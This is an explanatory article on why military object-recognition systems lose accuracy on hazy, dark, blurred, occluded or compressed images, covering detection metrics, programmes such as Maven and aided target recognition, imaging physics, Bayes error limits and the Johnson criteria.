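# Why military object-recognition AI fails on grainy, obscured and poorly lit images

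## What recognition models do and how armed forces use them

Object recognition is the branch of computer vision in which software finds and names the objects in an image. Armed forces use it on images from drones, satellites and thermal cameras, mostly to locate vehicles, vessels, other drones and people faster than human analysts can. Nearly all current systems use neural networks that learn from example images, and many of them lose accuracy when an image is grainy, blurred, hazy, partly blocked or dark. The general term for such defects is degradation, which means any process that makes an image a poorer record of the scene.

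A small reconnaissance drone might film an armoured vehicle at dusk from two kilometres away, through haze, with the vehicle parked against a line of trees. The frame has about two million pixels (1,920 by 1,080). With the lens zoomed in to a view some 350 metres wide, the vehicle covers roughly 40 pixels by 14, or 560 in all. At noon in clear air, those pixels would show a dark hull, a turret and a row of road wheels. At dusk the sensor collects little light, so random speckle covers the hull, and the haze shifts the vehicle and the trees towards the same grey. A patient soldier at the screen might still suspect that something is there, but software that marked the vehicle at noon may miss it.

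### From pixels to a labelled box

Classification gives a whole image one label from a fixed list, such as "truck" or "armoured vehicle". It suits a picture already cropped around an object, but is little use for a drone frame in which more than 99.9 per cent of the pixels show hillside. Object detection, which is harder, finds each object in the image, draws a box around it and names its class. In video, tracking then links the boxes from frame to frame, so the operator sees one moving vehicle instead of thirty separate detections a second. If the detector misses a vehicle for a few frames, the tracker can keep following it by predicting its position, but after a longer gap it drops the track.

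A network receives an image as a grid of numbers, with one brightness value per pixel for a thermal image and three for a colour image. The network multiplies these numbers by adjustable weights, adds up the products, passes the sums through a simple non-linear function, and repeats this over many layers. The last layer gives each class a score, and a final step turns the scores into positive values that add up to one.

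Training adjusts the network's weights, which start out random. People first label a large stock of images by hand. The network scores a batch of these images, a formula called the loss measures how wrong the scores are, and an algorithm shifts every weight slightly in the direction that makes the loss smaller. This repeats with new batches, often for millions of rounds. A common loss for classification is −ln(*p*), where *p* is the score the network gave to the correct class. If the network scores a picture of an armoured vehicle at 0.60 for "armoured vehicle", the loss is 0.51; at 0.05, it is 3.0. Detectors add a term for the mismatch between the predicted box and the box a person drew. Nobody specifies which features the network should use, so the weights come to encode whatever lowers the loss on the training images, whether that is the outline of a turret or the colour of the sand behind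 it.

Most recognition models are convolutional networks or vision transformers. A convolutional network slides small grids of weights, often three pixels by three, across the image. Its early layers respond to edges and spots, and later layers combine those responses into larger patterns such as wheels or hulls. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches, typically 16 pixels square, and turns each patch into a list of numbers. It then computes how much information each patch should draw from every other patch, so even its early layers can relate distant parts of a scene. But in the dusk frame, the whole vehicle would overlap only three to eight patches.

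Vision-language models don't need a fixed list of classes. The best-known is CLIP, which the AI company OpenAI released in 2021. OpenAI trained its image network and text network together on 400 million captioned pictures, so that they turn a picture and its caption into similar lists of numbers. To classify a new image, the user writes candidate descriptions ("a photo of a tank", "a photo of a tractor") and the software picks the one whose numbers are closest to the image's. The user can therefore add a new kind of target by typing its name, but how well the model recognizes it depends on what the model learned from the captioned pictures.

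Detectors of every design propose many candidate boxes for each frame, each with a confidence score between 0 and 1. The software removes near-duplicates and shows only the boxes that score above a threshold someone has chosen. Suppose an armoured vehicle scores 0.91 at noon and 0.34 at dusk, and the threshold is 0.50. At dusk the software shows no box, just as it would for an empty hillside. Lowering the threshold to 0.30 would bring the vehicle back, but probably also add false detections, such as boulders or a barn. A score of 0.34 means a 34 per cent chance that the vehicle is there only if the detector is well calibrated, meaning that its scores match how often its detections are correct.

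### Hits, misses and false alarms

That trade has standard measures. Recall is the share of real objects that the model finds. Precision is the share of its detections that are real. Suppose that a set of test frames contains 20 armoured vehicles, and that an evaluator runs one detector on it at two thresholds:

| Threshold | Boxes drawn | Hits | False alarms | Misses | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
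| 0.50 | 15 | 12 | 3 | 8 | 12/20 = 60% | 12/15 = 80% |
| 0.30 | 24 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 16/20 = 80% | 16/24 = 67% |

Both rows use the same network, and the better setting depends on the consequences of each kind of error. A miss may let a column drive into an ambush, and a false alarm may send a munition at a farmer's tractor.

To decide whether a detection counts as a hit, evaluators usually divide the area shared by the predicted and true boxes by the total area the two cover, and require a ratio of at least 0.5. This threshold is strict for small objects. If the detector draws a box of the right size around the distant vehicle but places it five pixels too high, the boxes share 360 pixels and cover 760 in total, so the ratio is 0.47. The evaluator then records a miss and a false alarm, even though an operator would have found the box useful.

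Mean average precision (mAP) summarizes a detector's precision and recall in one number. The evaluator lowers the confidence threshold step by step, plots precision against recall, and takes the area under the curve as the average precision for one class. The mean over all classes is the mAP, which runs from 0 to 1. It is useful for ranking detectors on the same test, but scores from different tests may not be comparable, because some evaluators require an overlap of 0.5 between predicted and true boxes and others average over increasingly strict requirements up to 0.95. mAP also combines results from many thresholds, while a soldier does not use a detector at all of them. If mAP falls from 0.60 to 0.40 in poor light, the operator cannot tell from the drop alone whether to expect more misses or more false alarms.

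### Where armed forces use these models

Military uses differ most in how much time a person has to examine the picture before something happens. Analysts of recorded drone video have the most time. The Pentagon started Project Maven for them in April 2017, when drones were producing far more footage than the staff could watch. In Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Algorithmic Warfare Cell Gets Its First Mission* (2017), General Jack Shanahan, who ran the project, complained that analysts spent 80 per cent of their time on mundane chores that went with staring at video, such as typing what they saw into a spreadsheet.

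The first models covered 38 classes of object, mainly those that mattered in the fight against the Islamic State, according to the Department of War's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year’s End*. Analysts and a data-labelling company prepared the military's own footage for training. Colonel Drew Cukor, who led the team, hoped one analyst would eventually do the work of two or three, and said AI would not be selecting targets in combat "any time soon".

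Maven has since grown into the Maven Smart System, a command-and-control platform developed by the software company Palantir. Image recognition is now one of its many functions. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* describes a platform that draws on more than 150 data sources and uses vision models trained on millions of labelled images. Yellow boxes mark potential targets, and blue boxes mark friendly forces and no-strike zones. Use grew quickly during the 2026 war with Iran. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, quotes a senior Pentagon official who said the system had about 50,000 users in January and over 100,000 in September. Tom's Hardware had reported "more than 20,000 active users" in March, so the two sources probably count users differently. Also in March, the deputy secretary, Steve Feinberg, directed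 that Maven become a program of record by the end of September, a status that brings stable long-term funding. Terrill (2026), in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, reported that a licence that took effect on 1 October opened the system to every Marine Corps command.

Officials credit Maven with helping US forces to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of that war. That figure does not measure how many of the targets a vision model found first, or how many of its boxes were wrong. Palantir says that its software makes no lethal decisions and that people select and approve the targets, according to Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026).

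The US Army is developing aided target recognition (AiTR), software that marks and names possible targets for a person to judge. The older, broader term, automatic target recognition (ATR), also covers systems that use radar returns and systems in which no person judges the targets. *C5ISR Center research connects aided target recognition with small UAS* (Lafontaine, 2025) describes trials in which a squad's small drone flew to an area, searched it and sent back detections without further human control. The soldiers could then choose which detection to nominate for attack. The programme's lead said at the time that AiTR "has not yet been fielded". ExecutiveGov's *Army C5ISR Center Tests Aided Target Recognition for Drones* reports that by late October 2026 the Army had adapted the software with an operational unit and was preparing a live flight test at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona.

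Operators have only seconds to judge an incoming drone. In May 2026 Military Times reported that the Pentagon was seeking AiTR for the remotely operated gun turrets of military vehicles, and later for small arms. The turret system must detect drones weighing up to 55 pounds at ranges beyond 600 metres, distinguish them from birds, and keep a human in the loop. A drone half a metre across would span about nine pixels at 600 metres through the zoom lens in the dusk example.

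*Army orders rifle-mounted smart scopes to down small drones* (Schogol, 2026) reports that the Army ordered a similar rifle sight, Smart Shooter's SMASH 2000LE, for $10.7 million. The soldier locks on to a target, and computer vision tracks it and times the shot. *Smart Shooter secures counter-UAS contract from JIATF-401* (Swagath, 2026) reported on 1 October that a further contract, from the Pentagon's counter-drone task force, allows orders of up to $150 million.

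Some attack drones leave no time for a human check at the end of the flight. Jamming tends to cut a drone's radio link as it nears its target, so developers in Ukraine have built software that steers the last stretch. The pilot selects the target while the link still works, and the software then tracks that part of the image and flies the drone towards it. Much of this requires no recognition, because the software can follow a patch of pixels without identifying what it shows. Claims of fuller autonomy need careful reading. EIN Presswire's *Seeing Further, Striking Deeper*, a press release on a US Army exercise, describes a new munition that "independently identified" a high-priority threat, but that phrase could apply to a seeker that homes in on radar emissions as well as one that recognises images.

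### The argument from training

Why, then, might the screen stay empty at dusk? One common explanation blames the way the model learned. Set out in full, it has four steps:

1. The degraded image still holds enough information to recognise the object.
2. Battlefield images differ from the images on which the model trained.
3. The model relies on properties of the image that degradation removes or distorts.
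4. So the failure comes from training, and suitable training would prevent it.

The claim about information matters most. If haze and speckle have removed every difference between a vehicle's hull and the trees around it, training cannot restore it, and only another sensor, a closer pass or a longer look can help. How much information is enough also depends on the task. About 560 noisy pixels may be enough to tell a vehicle from a boulder but not an enemy's vehicle from an ally's.

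Soldiers have reported successes when little of a target is visible. Military Times' *How in-house tech and soldier tinkering is changing the Army* (2024) describes an exercise in which the 101st Airborne Division used Shrike, an Army-made drone application. The division's commander said the software could recognise a vehicle under camouflage netting from an exposed wheel, a bumper or part of a windshield. This is a commander's description, not a measured hit rate, but it suggests that a small visible part may be enough. The example also shows the role of training data, because the drone had first flown over the opposing side's motor pool to scan the vehicles, which few real enemies would allow.

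Steps 2 and 3 explain the errors only in combination, when battlefield images lack the properties the network relies on. A difference between training images and images in use, which researchers call distribution shift, does not always cause errors. A network trained only on daylight images might rely on outlines that are still visible at dusk. Relying on fragile detail also does no harm as long as the detail is present. Researchers can test the explanation by altering one property of an image at a time and checking whether the network's answer changes.

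Even if all three premises are true, they don't fully support the conclusion. Suitable training requires labelled images of the relevant vehicles in similarly poor visibility, and an army may have none until the war has begun. Training might also raise recall on hazy images but cause more false alarms or lower accuracy on clear ones, in which case the conclusion should be that training reduces failures, not that it prevents them. Some failures result from the confidence threshold. If the network scored the vehicle at 0.34 and a threshold of 0.50 hid it, an operator could lower the threshold to restore the box without retraining the network, but would have to accept false detections such as the boulders and the barn.

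In practice, the Army still leans towards the fourth step. According to ExecutiveGov, it trains its AiTR models on target imagery from a range of environments so that they can spot hidden or camouflaged targets in degraded conditions. This is a stated aim, given without recall or precision figures.

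## How images become grainy, blurred, hazy, blocked or dark

"Degraded conditions" can mean haze, an out-of-focus lens, too little light reaching the sensor or a weak radio link, each of which changes the pixels differently. Researchers use software functions to degrade test images. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) classifies 59 of these functions by their main visual effect and by the stage at which the real fault would arise: the environment, the lens and sensor, the camera's processing and video encoding, or the transfer of the data.

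They sorted the faults by cause as well as appearance because faults that look alike can have different causes. A vehicle may look blurred because the camera missed focus, because something moved during the exposure, or because software smoothed away speckle. Refocusing corrects missed focus and a shorter exposure reduces motion blur, but neither helps if the camera's software has smoothed the picture.

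### Between the camera and the target

Haze, smoke and dust fill the air with small particles. These scatter some of the target's light away from the camera and scatter other light, mostly from the sky, towards it. The standard formula for the brightness *I* of a hazy pixel is:

*I* = *J t* + *A* (1 − *t*), with *t* = exp(−*b d*)

Here *J* is the brightness the pixel would have in clear air, and *A* is the brightness of the haze. The transmission, *t*, is the share of the target's light that reaches the camera. It falls as the distance *d* increases and as *b* increases, where *b* measures how strongly the air scatters and absorbs light.

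If *b* is 1 per kilometre, which corresponds to a visibility of roughly four kilometres, then *t* is exp(−2), or 0.135, for the vehicle at dusk two kilometres away. If the hull has a brightness of 60 on a scale from 0 to 255, the trees 40 and the haze 200, the camera records about 181 for the hull and 178 for the trees. Haze adds the same 173 to both, so the difference between them shrinks from 20 levels to 2.7, or 13.5 per cent of the original contrast. At one kilometre 37 per cent would remain, and at four kilometres less than 2 per cent.

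*AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026) uses this formula to add smoke and dust to photographs for a civilian test of search-and-rescue drones. It colours the smoke grey and the dust brown, and varies *t* across the frame to make the haze uneven. Its heaviest smoke has an average *b d* of 1.39, which leaves about 25 per cent of the contrast, so it is less hazy than the worked example.

Solid objects block the target's light completely. This is called occlusion, and its pattern matters as well as its extent. Van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues (2025), in *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification*, distinguish contiguous occlusion, which hides large connected regions, from dispersed occlusion, which hides many small spots. They imitated both by painting pixels mid-grey on photographs of 18 classes of military vehicle. They slid a grey area across the picture to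 imitate a vehicle emerging from behind a building, and used six vertical bars to imitate a view through vegetation. Thin streaks represented rain, and dots one to three pixels wide represented snow.

They also blanked random squares of a 10-by-10 grid to imitate foliage or sensor faults. The paper describes this pattern as dispersed in one place and counts it as contiguous in another, and it fits neither category neatly.

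Suppose an obstruction hides half of the dusk vehicle's 560 pixels. If a wall covers the rear half, the front 20 by 14 pixels remain intact. If the hidden pixels are instead scattered at random, a patch of three by three pixels has only a 1-in-512 chance of staying intact, so hardly any wheel or edge remains complete. In tests by van Woerden and colleagues, rain and snow patterns reduced accuracy more than larger blocks did. Real snowflakes move between frames, so a video can reveal pixels that a single frame hides, but this helps less with leaves and camouflage nets, which mostly stay in place.

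### In the lens

Even in clear air, a distant target covers few pixels. The dusk vehicle measures 40 by 14 pixels at two kilometres and 20 by 7 at four, so doubling the distance leaves a quarter of the pixels. An operator can zoom in to recover them, but this narrows the view and makes camera shake move the image across more pixels.

Zooming in helps only while the lens can form a sharp enough image. Light is a wave, so it spreads slightly after passing through a lens, an effect called diffraction. Martynov (2026), in *Notes on Images and Communication*, gives the smallest angle a lens can resolve as 1.22 *λ*/*D*, where *λ* is the wavelength and *D* is the lens's diameter. For green light, with a wavelength of 0.55 micrometres, a lens about 7 millimetres across can just resolve the angle that one pixel covers in the dusk example. Zooming in further without a wider lens would enlarge the blur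 along with the vehicle.

Missed focus can degrade an image more. When the sensor sits slightly in front of or behind the plane of sharp focus, each point in the scene spreads into a disc. The disc's radius equals the lens's radius multiplied by the focusing error and divided by the distance from the lens to the sharp image. For a lens 12 millimetres across that forms its image 33 millimetres behind it, an error of 0.05 millimetres produces a disc 9 micrometres in radius. On a sensor with 3-micrometre pixels, that disc is six pixels across, nearly half the vehicle's height in the image. A wider lens would collect more light but also enlarge the disc.

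Both kinds of blur mix the light of neighbouring points. Fine detail, such as a row of wheels, fades first, while large shapes keep most of their contrast. Martynov adds that the faded detail may still be visible if the image has little noise, so the same blur does less harm at noon than at dusk, when images are noisier.

### In the sensor

Most graininess in a dark picture comes from the light itself. A sensor converts photons into electrons, and photons arrive at random, so two pixels that view equally bright surfaces collect slightly different numbers of electrons. If the average is *N*, the typical deviation is √*N*. Physicists call this variation shot noise, and every camera has it, however well made.

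The sensor's electronics add further random error, called read noise, when they measure the charge in each pixel. The European Machine Vision Association combines the two sources in its standard for testing cameras, EMVA (2021). Leaving out a small term for rounding, its formula for the signal-to-noise ratio is:

SNR = *N* / √(*N* + *r*²)

where *N* is the average number of electrons from light and *r* is the read noise, also in electrons. *N* rises in proportion to the exposure time, the area of the pixel and the intensity of the light that reaches it.

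A camera with a read noise of 5 electrons might view a vehicle 10 per cent brighter than the trees behind it. At noon, a pixel might collect 10,000 electrons from the trees. The noise is √10,025, or about 100 electrons, and the vehicle adds 1,000, so the brightness difference is about 10 times the noise of one pixel. At dusk, the same pixel might collect 100 electrons from the trees. The vehicle adds only 10, and the noise is √125, or about 11.2, so the difference is about 0.9 times the noise. A randomly chosen vehicle pixel will then be darker than a randomly chosen tree pixel roughly one time in four.

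A better sensor would barely change this. *proto-Lightspeed* (2026) describes an astronomy camera with a read noise of only 0.58 electrons, but even a read noise of zero would raise the dusk figure only from 0.9 to 1.0, because shot noise would remain. Averaging over many pixels helps more. The hull covers hundreds of pixels, so its average brightness is much more certain than the brightness of any single pixel, but a wheel a few pixels wide gains little.

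Brightening the finished picture doesn't help either, because it multiplies the signal and the noise equally. Amplifying the signal before the camera converts it into whole grey levels can help. If the camera is set so that 10,000 electrons give a grey level of 128, the 10-electron difference at dusk is about an eighth of one level, and rounding will usually erase it.

The assumed drop from 10,000 electrons to 100 is 6.6 photographic stops, each of which halves the light. The darkest setting in *AegisBench* removes 4.47 stops, which Vinaykumar and Kamasani compare to a dim dusk exposure. In this example, that would leave about 450 electrons and a brightness difference about twice the noise.

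Other sensor faults stay the same from frame to frame. Pixels differ slightly in their sensitivity and in the signal they give in total darkness, which can produce spots or stripes. Averaging several frames from a still camera reduces the random speckle but leaves this pattern in place. Heat also releases electrons inside the sensor, and EMVA counts their random variation as noise. These electrons build up during the exposure, so they matter most when a warm camera takes long exposures in the dark.

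### Short exposures and long ones

A camera can collect more light by exposing each frame longer, but anything that moves during the exposure then smears across the image. *Robust Scene Inference under Noise-Blur Dual Corruptions* (Goyal, Lalonde and colleagues, 2022) treats noise and blur as a pair because changing the exposure to reduce one increases the other.

Suppose the 100 electrons at dusk come from an exposure of one millisecond, and the drone's sway turns the camera by one degree per second. In the zoomed view, that moves the image by about 190 pixels per second. Longer exposures have these effects:

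| Exposure | Electrons per pixel | Brightness difference divided by noise | Length of smear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 millisecond | 100 | 0.9 | 0.2 pixels |
| 10 milliseconds | 1,000 | 3.1 | 1.9 pixels |
| 33 milliseconds | 3,300 | 5.7 | 6.3 pixels |

At 30 frames per second, each exposure can last at most about 33 milliseconds, which is long enough to smear every point over 6.3 pixels. If the vehicle's road wheels are about five pixels apart, that smear largely merges them into one band. Matching the noon image would take a 100-millisecond exposure and smear every point over 19 pixels, about half the vehicle's length. A stabilised camera mount reduces the smear from sway, but not the smear from the vehicle's own motion.

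How much motion blur harms detection depends on the length of the smear relative to the target. Vinaykumar and Kamasani scaled their blur to the size of the frame, so the strongest blur was 100 pixels long in one set of photographs and 16 in another. Most of the people in both sets fall in the same range of sizes in pixels, so the same nominal severity blurred them much more heavily in the first set.

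### In the processing and on the radio link

The camera's processor turns the sensor's readings into video. It reconstructs the colours, adjusts the brightness and often smooths out noise, which can also remove faint detail. Some noise filters combine several frames, which can leave a ghostly trail behind a moving vehicle. Becker and colleagues class this ghosting as a processing fault because it comes from neither the scene nor the lens.

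Video also has to fit within the radio link's capacity. Uncompressed colour video at 1,920 by 1,080 pixels and 30 frames per second needs about 1.5 gigabits per second. If the link carries 5 megabits per second, the encoder must shrink the data by a factor of about 300.

JPEG, a common format for still pictures, loses detail through rounding. The encoder divides the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a sum of coarse and fine patterns. It then rounds the strength of each pattern, so coarsely under heavy compression that weak patterns become zero. Most video formats use a similar method. In the hazy frame, where the hull and the trees differ by 2.7 grey levels, strong compression can flatten both into the same smooth blocks. Graininess makes the problem worse because speckle is also fine detail, so the encoder either uses scarce data to store it or discards it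 along with real texture.

Video encoders also save data by sending most frames as changes to earlier ones. If the link loses part of a complete frame, the error can spread through later frames until another complete one arrives. The picture may freeze, break into blocks or show a vehicle where it was a moment ago. Becker and colleagues class lost frames as transfer faults. They also found that standard tests with added noise or blur poorly represent the abrupt breakdowns among simulated camera and data-link failures. Losses on the link affect software at a ground station, but not software that analyses frames on the drone before they are sent.

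The detection software may shrink the picture once more. Becker and colleagues tested detectors with an input size of 640 pixels. Scaling the dusk frame down to that width would reduce the vehicle to about 13 by 5 pixels, a ninth of its original pixel count. Vinaykumar and Kamasani limited this loss by cutting each of their largest photographs, which were 4,000 by 3,000 pixels, into 20 overlapping tiles. Tiling preserves small targets, but the detector must process 20 pictures instead of one.

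### Faults of thermal cameras

Thermal cameras record the infrared radiation that objects emit according to their temperature, so they don't need daylight, but their images usually contain less detail. Many thermal cameras work at wavelengths of around 10 micrometres, about 18 times that of green light, and blur from diffraction increases in proportion to wavelength. To match the detail of the daylight camera in the dusk example, a thermal camera would need a lens about 13 centimetres across instead of 7 millimetres, which would be a heavy load for a small drone. Thermal sensors also tend to have fewer pixels. A sensor 640 pixels wide covering the same 350 metres would put about 13 by 5 pixels on the vehicle.

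Contrast in a thermal image depends mainly on differences in temperature. The hot engine of a vehicle that has just stopped is easy to see, but after several hours the vehicle may be about as warm as the ground around it. Metal and soil also heat and cool at different rates, so their temperatures often cross twice a day, typically in the morning and around sunset. Near those times, a parked vehicle can almost disappear from the image even if the camera is working perfectly.

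Suppose a thermal camera's noise is equivalent to a temperature difference of 0.05°C. An engine cover 10°C warmer than the ground differs from it by 200 times the noise. A hull only 0.05°C warmer differs by no more than the noise itself, so it is about as faint as the vehicle in the ordinary dusk image. Both thermal and ordinary cameras can therefore perform poorly at dusk.

A thermal camera's pixels respond unevenly, and their responses drift as the camera warms up, covering the picture with a fixed pattern. Many cameras correct this by briefly closing a shutter and measuring its uniform surface, which interrupts the video. Uncooled sensors, the cheaper and lighter kind that small drones usually carry, also respond slowly, so a fast-moving target leaves a trail.

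### When several faults combine

On a hazy evening, darkness and haze each weaken the same small difference in brightness, and the losses multiply. Suppose the haze is as bright as the trees, so that each pixel still collects the same number of electrons. With a one-millisecond exposure, the brightness difference between one hull pixel and the trees compares with the noise as follows:

| | Clear air | Haze (*b* = 1 per km, at 2 km) |
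|---|---|---|
| Noon | 10 | 1.4 |
| Dusk | 0.9 | 0.12 |

Haze removes most of the difference and adds light that brings its own shot noise. A 33-millisecond exposure of the hazy dusk frame would raise the figure from 0.12 to about 0.8, but at the assumed rate of sway it would also blur the wheels together.

The order of the faults matters too. A lens blurs the scene before the sensor adds noise, so an out-of-focus picture has soft shapes covered in sharp speckle. Smoothing software acts after the sensor, so it softens the speckle as well. Replacing each pixel with the average of a three-by-three patch cuts independent noise to a third. A researcher who adds noise to a clean photograph and then blurs it therefore imitates smoothing software instead of a badly focused lens. Becker and colleagues recommend that researchers always state the order in which they apply degradations.

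They applied only one degradation at a time in their main experiments, which makes it easier to trace a fall in accuracy to its cause. Vinaykumar and Kamasani did the same, but note that a real flood at night would combine several degradations. So a detector's separate scores for haze and for darkness are likely to overstate how well it will work on a hazy evening.

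## When the image no longer holds the answer

The argument that training explains these failures assumes that the degraded image still holds enough information to recognise the object. A missed detection doesn't show whether it does, because the pixels may have lost the details that distinguished the vehicle from the trees, or the network may have failed to use them.

### The lowest possible error

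Statisticians describe the first kind of failure with the Bayes error, the lowest error rate that any classifier could reach on a given kind of image. Imagine collecting every photograph that has exactly the same pixel values as the one on the screen. If 70 per cent of them show one type of tank and 30 per cent show another, the best policy is always to name the first type, and it will be wrong 30 per cent of the time. The Bayes error averages these unavoidable mistakes over all images:

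Bayes error = 1 − average of max *P*(class | image)

Here max *P*(class | image) is the probability of the likeliest class, given the pixels.

Nobody knows these probabilities for real battlefield photographs, so nobody can calculate their Bayes error exactly. But the error rate of any working classifier, human or machine, sets an upper limit on it, because the best possible classifier does at least as well. In a simple scene with known noise, a formula gives the exact value. If two equally likely possibilities differ by the same amount in each of *n* pixels, then:

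Bayes error = Φ(−*s*√*n* / 2)

where *s* is the brightness difference in one pixel divided by the noise, and Φ(*x*) is the chance that a random number from the standard bell curve falls below *x*.

For the vehicle at two kilometres, *s* was 10 at noon and 0.9 at dusk in clear air, and 1.4 and 0.12 in haze. The whole vehicle covers 560 pixels. Suppose also that one of two vehicle types carries a stowage box that covers nine pixels and stands out from the hull as much as the hull does from the trees. The lowest possible error rates are then:

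| Conditions | Is a vehicle there? (560 pixels) | Which type is it? (9 pixels) |
|---|---|---|
| Noon, clear | almost 0% | almost 0% |
| Noon, haze | almost 0% | 2% |
| Dusk, clear | almost 0% | 9% |
| Dusk, haze | 8% | 43% |

Lost information is a poor explanation for an empty screen on a clear evening, because 560 noisy pixels together leave almost no doubt that an object is there. On a hazy evening, even a perfect classifier would name the wrong type 43 per cent of the time, which is barely better than tossing a coin.

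These figures are optimistic because they apply to software that already has the exact location to check for a vehicle and the exact brightness of the trees behind it. Real trees vary in brightness, and a detector has to search the whole frame, so the true limits are higher.

### Details smaller than a pixel

Suppose two types of tank differ only in a fitting five centimetres square. Each pixel in the example covers about 18 centimetres, so the fitting fills 7.5 per cent of one pixel. If the fitting is 10 per cent brighter than the hull, that pixel receives 0.75 per cent more light. At noon the difference is about 75 electrons, against noise of about 100. At dusk it is less than one electron, against noise of about 11. The formula gives a Bayes error of 35 per cent at noon and 49 per cent at dusk.

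In good light, a detail smaller than a pixel can leave a weak trace, which software can detect only if it is given the exact pixel to check. At dusk the trace is practically gone, and no amount of training would bring a network's error below 49 per cent.

"A tracked vehicle" could still be a correct answer, because both types have tracks and a row of road wheels is much larger than the fitting. An operator who only needs to tell tanks from lorries doesn't need the missing detail. A system whose only classes are the two exact types can't give that answer, so its choice between them is a guess.

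A network that guesses can still score well when one type of tank is more common than another. If nine out of ten tanks in an area are of the first type and the rest are of the second, a network that always names the first type will be right 90 per cent of the time without using the image. Training on footage from that area would push the network towards that answer, because it lowers the loss. The network would then misidentify every tank of the second type, and those tanks might belong to an ally.

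### Why enhancement adds no information

An operator who can't make out the fitting might try to sharpen the picture. A theorem called the data-processing inequality limits how much this can achieve. If *Y* is the true label, *X* the recorded image and *Z* any version of the image that software computes from *X* alone, then:

*I*(*Y*; *Z*) ≤ *I*(*Y*; *X*)

*I* stands for mutual information, which measures in bits how much one thing reveals about another. Telling two equally common types of tank apart takes one bit. In the hazy dusk frame, the nine pixels of the stowage box supply about 0.02 bits, and by the theorem, no filter can raise that figure.

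A processed image can't support a better answer than the original could, because anyone who has the original can run the same software on it. It may support a worse one, for example when heavy compression merges a vehicle's hull and the trees around it into one smooth block.

Enhancement software trained on thousands of tank pictures can draw a crisp fitting where the camera recorded a blur, but the added detail is based on tanks in general. If two types of tank with different fittings produce the same pixels, the software will draw the same fitting on both, which will be wrong for at least one of them.

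Processing can still help a viewer who makes poor use of the original image. Raising the camera's gain, for example, may make a faint tank visible, although it makes the noise visible too. But in a 2008 study described in *History and Evolution of the Johnson Criteria*, a review for Sandia National Laboratories by Sjaardema, Smith and Birch (2015), contrast enhancement did not significantly improve people's recognition of targets. The study's researchers suspected that the image had never resolved the critical features. The theorem also covers only what software computes from one image, so another frame or a thermal camera can supply new information.

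### How close a trained network can come

The Bayes error is a theoretical limit, and a real network's error may be far above it. Reith and Wandell (2019) measured this gap in *A convolutional neural network reaches optimal sensitivity for detecting some, but not all, patterns*. They simulated a camera whose only noise was shot noise, at about 300 photons per pixel, and trained a convolutional network to decide whether a faint pattern was present. Because they had created both the pattern and the noise, they could calculate the best possible performance, called the ideal observer. They compared the network's sensitivity with the ideal observer's, where higher sensitivity means that less contrast is needed for reliable detection.

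The network's sensitivity was on average 3 per cent below the ideal observer's for regular stripes and about 6 per cent below for faces. It also matched the ideal observer when the pattern could appear in one of several places, but was about 18 per cent less sensitive on repetitive textures. On dense, irregular textures, the ideal observer was about three times as sensitive as the network, and in several cases a much simpler statistical method beat the network.

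Reith and Wandell trained the network separately for each pattern and contrast, on up to 300,000 images with exactly the noise used in the test. Even with this nearly perfect training, the network failed to use much of the information in the irregular textures and missed patterns that the ideal observer could detect. This counts against the last step of the argument from training. Some networks may need a different design as well as better examples. It is uncertain how far this applies to vehicles, since each task involved a single known pattern, while a vehicle can appear at any angle and against any background.

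### Rules for human viewers

Long before neural networks, armies needed to know how far away a soldier with a given camera could recognise a tank. The best-known answer came from John Johnson, who worked on night-vision equipment for the US Army. In 1958 he related a viewer's success to the finest pattern of dark and light bars that the viewer could resolve through the same equipment. One dark and one light bar make a line pair, or cycle. The Johnson criteria give the number of cycles that must fit across a target for a group of observers to succeed half the time. According to Sjaardema and colleagues, these numbers are:

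- 1.0 to detect that something of military interest is there
- 1.4 to see which way it is pointing
- 4.0 to recognise its class, such as a tank or a jeep
- 6.4 to identify the type within the class

A cycle needs at least two pixels, one for each bar. The vehicle at two kilometres is 14 pixels high, so at most seven cycles fit across its shorter side. A formula from 1974 converts the ratio of available to required cycles, *q*, into a probability of success when the viewer has unlimited time:

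*P* = *q*^*E* / (1 + *q*^*E*), with *E* = 2.7 + 0.7*q*

Applied to the example in good light, it gives:

| Height of the vehicle in the image | Detect | Recognise | Identify |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 pixels (2 km) | over 99% | 90% | 58% |
| 7 pixels (4 km) | over 99% | 39% | 13% |
| 5 pixels (2 km, frame shrunk to 640 pixels wide) | 98% | 16% | 5% |

The last row shows how much detail a detector may lose by shrinking its input. A person viewing the shrunken frame would still notice the vehicle but could rarely identify it.

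The table looks more precise than the evidence allows. Sjaardema and colleagues note that nobody originally expected the criteria to be used outside Johnson's branch. A 1998 report compiled eight sets of tests with visible-light images, in which people needed between 0.72 and 11.7 cycles for detection. Background clutter and the target's features account for some of the variation in such tests. In 2003 a researcher removed fuel drums, raised radars and similar giveaways from 12 kinds of tank, and observers found the task harder even though each tank was as large as before.

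The Army's later models correct some of these faults. ACQUIRE, from 1990, takes account of the target's width as well as its height. The Targeting Task Performance metric, or TTP, corrects a deeper problem. Vollmerhausen and Jacobs (2004), in *The Targeting Task Performance (TTP) Metric*, criticise Johnson's method for counting only the finest visible bars and ignoring how clearly the viewer sees everything coarser. TTP adds up the visibility of patterns at every scale:

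*V* = (√*A* / *R*) ∫ √(*C* / *CTF*(*ξ*)) d*ξ*

*A* is the target's area, *R* its distance and *C* its contrast with the background. *CTF*(*ξ*) is the lowest contrast at which a typical person using that camera and display can see bars of fineness *ξ*. The sum includes only patterns that the viewer can see. In the haze of the earlier example, 13.5 per cent of the contrast remains, so every pattern's contribution falls to at most 37 per cent (√0.135) of its previous value, and the faintest patterns drop out of the sum. Bijl, Reynolds and colleagues (2011) describe TTP as the US Army's standard model for predicting such performance.

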